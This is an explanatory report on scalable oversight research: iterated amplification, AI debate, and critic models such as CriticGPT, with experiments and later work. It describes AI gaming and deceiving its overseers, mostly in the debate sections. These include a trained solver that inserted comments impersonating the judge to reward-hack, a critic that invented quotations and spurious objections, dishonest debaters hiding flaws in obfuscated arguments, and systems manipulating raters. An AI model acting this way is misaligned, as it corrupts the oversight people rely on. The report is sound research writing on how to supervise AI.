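# OpenAI's scalable oversight research: amplification, debate, critics and prover-verifier games

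## The limits of human feedback, and iterated amplification

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that help people judge or train AI systems on tasks that people could not judge well unaided. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers at OpenAI published four such methods: iterated amplification, debate, trained critics and prover-verifier games. All four are meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models.

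*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the usual steps for training a model with human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs for the same task. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, whose scores predict the odds that a rater would prefer one output to another. They then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

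The reward model learns what raters approve of, and raters can only judge what they see. A program with a flaw they miss scores as well as a sound one, and if the flaw makes the program look better, training favours it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction, and may do so by keeping up false appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings. Hiring more raters does not help if they all miss the same flaws.

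The four methods rely on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it, at least for a checker who has help. Someone who could not design a city's transit system may still be able to tell which of two cost estimates is sounder. Amplification applies the same idea to questions, since a person who cannot answer a question may still know which other questions to ask first.

### The papers and the people

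- May 2018: Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose debate.
- October 2018: Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei publish iterated amplification.
- September 2021: OpenAI's alignment team, under Jan Leike and Christiano, trains a model to summarise whole books.
- June 2022: William Saunders and others on the same team train models to criticise summaries.
- June 2024: Nat McAleese and others publish CriticGPT, a model that points out faults in code.
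- July 2024: Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others publish their work on prover-verifier games.

Leike co-wrote both 2024 papers, which came out after he left OpenAI. He and co-founder Ilya Sutskever had led the company's "Superalignment" team, formed in July 2023 to work on controlling systems more capable than people, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Both men resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dropped the separate team and said other research groups would continue its work. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported Leike's complaint that the company had given the problem too little computing power.

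Leike went to Anthropic, a rival company that Quartz noted was founded by former OpenAI employees, including Amodei. Fortune (2024) reported that his new team would work on scalable oversight. By August 2024, Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, the first author of the book-summarising paper, had also left OpenAI, according to Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In September 2026, he announced in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, that he was returning to OpenAI as a member of its nonprofit board.

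### How amplification works

Christiano and colleagues had in mind tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour or reliably score an attempt. They started from the premise that a person with helpers can do better than any one helper alone. If the helpers are copies of the model in training, the model can learn from what the team produces, and the next team then has better helpers.

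In iterated amplification, a person H answers a question with help from copies of a model X. H asks a copy of X a useful subquestion, reads the reply, and asks another. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write this arrangement as Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to give the arrangement's answer in a single step, and the cycle repeats with the improved X.

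Training X this way would take more answers than a person could supply. The method therefore includes a second model, H′, that learns to imitate H's part in the team. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X. The system stores each transcript: the question, every subquestion and reply, and H's final answer.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestions H asks and what H concludes.
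3. H′ takes H's place and answers further questions with copies of X. The system stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains by supervised learning on those pairs.

H′ only has to split problems and combine the answers, so it should need far fewer human examples than X would need to learn whole solutions. But it needs constant retraining, because the replies it works with change as X improves.

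One of the paper's test tasks illustrates the cycle. Let s be a rule that rearranges 64 items, and let s²(x) be the result of applying s to item x twice. The task is to find where x ends up after k applications, for any k from 2 to 63. H can look up a single application of s and always gets it right. For larger numbers, H halves the number of applications using s²ⁿ(x) = sⁿ(sⁿ(x)), and applies s once more at the end if the number is odd, so s⁵(x) = s(s²(s²(x))). Suppose s sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 3. To find s⁵(1), H asks one copy of X for s²(1) and gets 7, asks another for s²(7) and gets 6, then looks up s(6) and answers 3.

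At the start X outputs noise, so the team gets only squares and cubes right, which H can work out from look-ups alone. X learns to copy those answers. The team can then compute powers four to seven, because each needs nothing harder from X than a square or a cube. Once X has learned those, the team can compute powers eight to 15, and two more doublings take it to 63. By then X answers in one step. The tree of subquestions was used only to generate training data, and X may compute the result quite differently.

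In amplification, the only standard for a right answer is the one implicit in how H splits questions and combines replies. X gets no outside signal about whether an answer is right. AlphaZero learned chess and Go through a similar cycle of search and imitation, but it had such a signal because the rules of those games determine who has won.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this kind. In each, X reads a block of data and answers questions about it.

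| Task | What X has to work out | Calls to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k rearrangements | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable, given a list of definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to the cluster that contains a given point | 20,000 |
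| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

Amplification was compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer to every training question. Amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". Supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples, against the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table. A label gives an answer, while a call only gives a way of splitting a question or combining replies, but both figures measure how much an outside expert would have to contribute, which the method aims to reduce. Amplification about doubled the computation per question, because producing each training target took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′.

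A hand-written program played H in place of a person, and it split every question correctly. The experiment is good evidence that the loop can be stable, meaning that X can learn from a target that moves as X improves. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it did not test whether people can split up real tasks. They also picked the training questions so that every subquestion was likely to come up in training, which a designer could not count on with transit systems. In its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI called the idea very preliminary and said that it planned to use human trainers later.

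### Summarising whole books

The later test with people used books, mostly novels, with an average length of more than 100,000 words. Having raters read a whole book before judging a summary would be very slow, and Wu and colleagues estimated that it would cost more than 50 times as much per piece of data as their own method. Their program instead cut the book into passages. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, summarised each passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary of the book. At each level, people wrote sample summaries or chose between two of the model's, looking only at the text the model had received at that step. Wu and colleagues used these samples and choices to train the model with RLHF.

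Wu and colleagues present this as a special case of amplification. It leaves out two parts of the original plan, because a fixed program did the splitting and no single model learned to go straight from book to summary. The work also counts as recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018. In that scheme, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate outputs on a harder one, and these assisted judgements train the reward model for the harder task.

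For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, which human summaries also sometimes received. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and on average they still scored well below the human ones.

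Summaries of whole books scored much lower than the summaries at any individual step, because mistakes at each level passed into the next. Raters at higher levels saw only the summaries below, so they could not notice when one was false. Training on every level did no better than training on the first small branch of the tree, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

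Splitting the book into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

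The project found some support for the idea that judging is easier than producing. People compared two summaries about three times as fast as they wrote one. For a model trained on 5,000 written examples, adding 5,000 comparisons helped about as much as adding 5,000 more examples. For a model trained on 10,000 examples, adding 10,000 comparisons helped clearly more than adding 10,000 more examples.

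### Can people split real questions?

In both OpenAI projects, a program split up the tasks, so neither project addresses the most basic objection, that some problems may not divide into parts a person can handle. Critics gave the example in 2018 of a team whose members each work for a single day, which is long enough to learn algebra but not calculus. It is hard to see how this team could invent a technique that depends on calculus. The team might blindly carry out a procedure that amounts to understanding calculus, but then no member could steer the result.

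Trials with people have had mixed results. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, ten minutes each, with only the notes and code that earlier players had left. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. One chain ran to 41 players, and a one-line bug remained at the end. The players were new to this way of working and many chains were short, so the result shows little more than that relay work is hard for beginners.

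According to Evans, the research organisation Ought ran a more controlled series of trials, with people and no machine learning, to find out whether methods like amplification and debate could work. In the trial that Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step at a time, without the rest of the tree or the review. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

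There were 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates for the deeper trees, 10 true claims and one false claim passed, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose that method after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. At one setting nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One tree concerned a film banned in China. Its subclaims seemed to establish that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement spread. In fact the reviewer was glad about its artistic treatment of history, but no single quotation could reveal the error.

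Christiano and colleagues anticipated such doubts. They wrote that the collaboration does not have to be efficient, and that "it just needs to help *at all*". If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one, X has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. The shortest-path task shows how little help may be enough. To find the first step of a route, the program that played H took X's current guess, got a second candidate from X or at random, and kept whichever looked closer. This did not reduce the problem to a simpler one, but repeating it often enough trained a working route-finder.

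The reply deals well with inefficiency. Amplification can tolerate a relay that takes ten times as long as one programmer, provided that it eventually gets further than one programmer would. The reply leaves open whether it does get further and whether the gains continue. An improvement of 10% per round compounds to a tenfold improvement in about 25 rounds, but if each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never passes about 21%. In the algorithmic tasks, a correct splitting rule guaranteed that progress could continue, but in the calculus example the gain might be zero just when the team needs a new idea. Ought's trial cannot settle this. Its judges did better with a tree than without one, but without one they had nothing to read. A test of amplification would need to compare a team with a single person who has the same material.

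### Errors and bad aims across many copies

Another objection is that errors may accumulate as copies rely on other copies. If X gets squares right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a team that needs two squares for a fifth power will be right about 90% of the time. Errors stayed under control in the 2018 experiment, probably because H could look up basic facts without error and return a question mark when replies contradicted each other. Book summarization had no such protection, and errors did accumulate. "It only has to help" is a weak answer to this objection, because a team can do better than a single copy on average while particular mistakes become more entrenched with every round.

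The same worry applies to aims, and critics of the proposal argued it more forcefully. A system made up of well-meaning people may not have good aims itself, because each person could operate one component of a machine without understanding what it computes, and their good intentions would then have no influence on the outcome. In a very large tree, some answers might also travel upwards because they are persuasive, whether or not they are true. X also only approximates the team. Each round trains on an imitation that contains earlier imitations, so a departure from human judgement too subtle for anyone to notice could grow.

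Christiano agreed that an assembly of well-behaved parts need not behave well. His plan was to start with weak models that pursue no harmful aim, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing a harmful aim, and repeat. He accepted that this would take more than amplification, because a stronger overseer would need some insight into the weaker model's reasoning and developers would need ways to prevent rare but very bad failures. He thought both problems were hard but did not see them as reasons for great pessimism. The 2018 paper's reply does not address this objection, since a team can do 10% better at its task and still be working towards the wrong end. Amplification is best understood as a proposal for where a training signal could come from, and much of the safety argument rests on other work.

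### The idea in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI continued one strand of amplification, the use of models to help a human evaluator, in CriticGPT. Christiano's own organisation, ARC, has moved to a different kind of method. It wants to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, flag signs of deception or of gaming the reward, and train against those flags. It also hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. The plan still needs what ARC calls "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores outputs and can be slow and impractical. A vast amplified team of people could in principle serve as this function, even if nobody ever ran it.

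Christiano does not claim that any of this already solves the problem. In November 2026, he gave no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligent AI under human control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AI systems will work out the answer themselves while AI research is accelerating.

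## Debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a person, who only has to decide which one argued better. Amplification depends on a person who knows which subquestions to ask, but in debate the opposing system does that work because it gains by exposing mistakes.

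### The rules of the game

Two debaters, usually copies of one model, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both debaters train to win as often as possible. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

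Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits, but doesn't need one if both debaters play well, because each has already chosen the strongest arguments available.

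The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, but the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. If the claim is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should lead both debaters towards it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question.

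### What a limited judge can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

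Suppose a polynomial-time program H replaces the human judge. On its own, H can answer questions in P. If Alice may submit a statement x, H can answer questions in NP, because x can be the proof. If Bob may then reply with a statement y, the answer to question q is "yes" when Alice has an x that wins against every possible y. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard result, one can write any PSPACE question in this form with a polynomial number of turns. So for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play on both sides gives the right answer.

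For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The true count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range | True count | Alice's claim | How she divides it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
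| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks one number, 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. Dividing her total of seven differently would not have helped, because if the total is false, at least one half must be false. If she had given the correct total of six and divided it correctly, Bob would have had no false half to pick. Each round halves the range, so a debate over the number of primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds, and the judge still only does some addition and checks one number.

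PSPACE can also be defined recursively, as the set of problems that a tree of subquestions of polynomial depth can solve. Amplification matches this definition, just as debate matches the one based on games. Irving and colleagues therefore expect the two methods to be able to solve a similar range of problems in theory.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and give several reasons why human judges may be less reliable. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Many judgements also require weighing a large number of weak clues, while a debate follows a single line of argument.

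### The digit experiment

The paper's one reported experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, rather than language. Irving and colleagues first trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a second judge that saw only four pixels was right 48.2% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then each named a digit, one correctly and one falsely. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

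Debate raised accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was strict in that the honest debater had to beat the liar on all nine wrong digits, but the liar had to commit to a digit before the first pixel. Without that commitment, the liar could switch digits during the game, and accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, so the judge always worked from true evidence, which a judge of spoken or written arguments cannot count on. The debaters were also search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score them. The experiment therefore shows that near-perfect play favours honesty in this game, but not that training would find such play. The researchers also informally played a version in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed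 a cat or a dog, and found it very hard to lie successfully.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know what had been said since. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, long arguments containing a fatal mistake that neither side can locate, which a dishonest debater can often build.

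Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime by dividing the range where the smaller factor could be into a thousand intervals and claiming, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number. If she contests a claim at random, it will almost certainly be true, and she will lose.

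If the judge sides with whoever built a long argument, obfuscated arguments win, but siding with the critic would make long, sound arguments lose. A sound argument with a thousand steps looks almost the same as an obfuscated one, and a dishonest critic can also insist that there must be a flaw in it somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust the factoring trick, but they saw no similar sign of obfuscation in the physics arguments.

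The theorem avoids the problem because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They believed the same limit applies to amplification.

### New rules, and Leike's reply

Irving later worked on the problem at Google DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent looks for a faulty step, and the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

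This prevents the dishonest side from hiding a flaw, because the honest side can go through every step. But somebody has to write all the steps down. A programmer would have to document why each part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original game was attractive because it could settle questions whose full arguments are too long to write, and doubly-efficient debate loses that ability.

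*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins. In the factoring example, Bob could give each stretch a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot show that any of his figures is wrong, and over a thousand stretches the 0.1% doubts add up to enough to defeat her argument.

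Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computing power than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the true ones. An honest Bob therefore beats a dishonest Alice on average. An honest Alice can win only if she can split the problem into subclaims that she can settle and her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. A chain of a thousand steps that must all hold is not stable, even if every step is true. An argument that a piece of software works is closer to stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because doubt about any one test does not overturn it.

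When a true answer has only unstable arguments, Alice loses. That is safer than accepting a false answer, but it limits what the method can be used for. The proof does not show how many important questions have stable arguments. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error.

Jan Leike thought people had made too much of obfuscated arguments. In a July 2023 online discussion of OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which the blog thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, he wrote that there had never been good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling "would scale indefinitely". He did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in some of the work that mattered most to his team, such as alignment research. Christiano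 replied that there was little sign yet of a practical problem for systems modestly more capable than people. But he thought neither debate nor amplification would scale indefinitely without major new ideas, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the reason.

Leike replied that debate only needs to work until AI systems can help find something better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, objected that checking can be easy in 99% of cases and still fail where it matters, because deception is most likely in the other 1%.

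### Debate with human and model judges

Debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) attributes this partly to what the judge could see. Debate often beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but it helped less or not at all when the judge had the same material.

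Their own experiment used the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles. The same model also acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the solver also defended its answer to the judge without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

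| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

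The last column covers a reviewed set of correct verdicts. Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes in the other two could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tests the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

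Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, although in theory debate gets its power from the long exchange of points and counterpoints. In the three successful pairings, leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained a model through debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters. Reward hacking means learning to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the comparison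 run, Alice trained without Bob.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. When trained directly on the correct answers, she reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability could matter a great deal on tasks with no known answers, where developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

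The game worked only when the length of Bob's critiques was limited. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words. Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for opposing Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the judge was weakened, he made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They note that in a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

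These results count against any general claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the main experiment, though, Alice could not refute anything because Bob spoke last. When the researchers weakened the judge and let Alice reply, her accuracy was close to her accuracy with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training, or with very weak judges, than Elasky and colleagues found when they measured only verdicts.

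*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported on experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger flight. In the main debate condition, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

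Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that heard from a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, so each result is based on roughly a hundred people. The 57.6% accuracy after debate is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

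Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. In another test, the researchers first told models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for GPT-4o and ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it made no clear difference for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

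The comparison with people is loose. Most of the models started with far higher scores than the people did when they weren't given those instructions, so they had less room to improve. A model that was given the instructions and ignored good evidence may have been following them.

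## Models trained to criticise answers, from summaries to CriticGPT

A model that writes critiques lists specific faults in an answer, as a debater does, but nobody replies, and a person judges the list. Leaving out the reply may lose little, since Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that the critic's first statement gave almost all of debate's benefit. OpenAI began training models to critique summaries in 2022 and code two years later.

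### Criticising summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked with short summaries that cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. People wrote critiques of model-written summaries, and the team fine-tuned a model in the style of GPT-3 to imitate them. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and only the last words, "Minecraft Steve", show that he is a video game character. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game. The team trained the same model to summarise and to criticise, so as a critic it should be able to recognise any mistake that it could recognise as a summariser.

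To test whether the critiques helped, the team collected three summaries for each question. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers then listed every fault they could find. The half who first saw eight critiques from the model listed about 50% more faults than the others. On the model's own summaries, unaided readers found something wrong in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those who saw the critiques found something wrong in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

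A longer list could contain more false complaints, so the people who had planted the flaws checked the lists for those summaries. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of valid complaints hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), while the number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. However, readers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional faults found across the experiment were minor. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most.

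In a separate comparison, people found the model's critiques clearly less helpful than human ones. A critic can therefore be useful without being better than the person it helps, if it notices some things the person misses.

### Faults that a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain all the flaws it detects. They trained the model to say whether a summary had any flaws, yes or no, and compared these verdicts with its critiques. To do this, they had the model write two summaries of the same passage and chose the better one in two ways. The first method used the verdicts. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, a person rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the summary with the less serious criticisms was kept.

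If the model could put everything it detected into words, the two methods should choose answers about equally well. On summaries, choosing by verdict worked better, and the gap did not shrink with larger models. Verdicts also worked better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. A gap in favour of verdicts is a problem for oversight, because a reader who relies on critiques will not learn about faults that the critic detects but leaves out. But Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have no specific fault to report. It might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be worse.

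Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported a different result with code. The team trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time, so a yes-or-no verdict is evidently a poor measure of what a model can find.

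### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic in the 2024 paper was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Given a question and a program written to answer it, CriticGPT writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the code. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that this check would also accept files in a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir-old". It also wrote that opening the file in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which is a minor objection at best.

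The 2022 critic had only imitated human critiques. CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, in these steps:

1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, edits a subtle bug into it, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
2. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate whether each one catches the inserted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
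3. A reward model learns the overall rankings, and the critic trains against it.
4. When the critic is in use, a search produces 28 critiques of each program and picks one.

OpenAI inserted bugs into code because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when nobody had identified a bug beforehand. Much ordinary code has no serious fault, an obscure complaint can be hard to check, and contractors cannot mark a critique down for missing a bug that they have missed themselves. An inserted bug gives them one fault they know is there, so they can tell whether a critique missed it, but not whether its other complaints are true. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in automated tests that used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

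The search deals with a trade-off. A critique with more comments is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The search makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, in four different versions. It keeps the two versions with the highest reward scores, extends each in four ways, and continues like this for four rounds. That gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest total:

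total = reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another comments on four and scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1, but with a bonus of 0.2 the longer one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. A larger bonus therefore favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. OpenAI could change the bonus without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT commented on four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because a proper test would need a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

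### How well it did

The team tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT mistakes that a rater had already caught. The natural bugs were more realistic, but easier to find and less serious on average.

| Critiques compared | Type of bug | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person | Inserted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT and a person | Natural | 63% |
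| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | Natural | 60% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | Natural | 63% |

The people in these comparisons came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's outputs for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, and could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. The researchers think some people could surely beat the models, but the comparison with contractors is still the relevant one for RLHF, which depends on the raters a company employs.

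Training a larger model also catches more bugs, but McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model trained in the usual ChatGPT way would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the critic, even when the critic didn't use the search. This is a simple extrapolation, and it applies to inserted bugs, the kind the critic was trained on. On natural bugs, the critic without the search was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to ignore types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. ChatGPT had also had more training, and the critic was more thorough and more accurate than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount.

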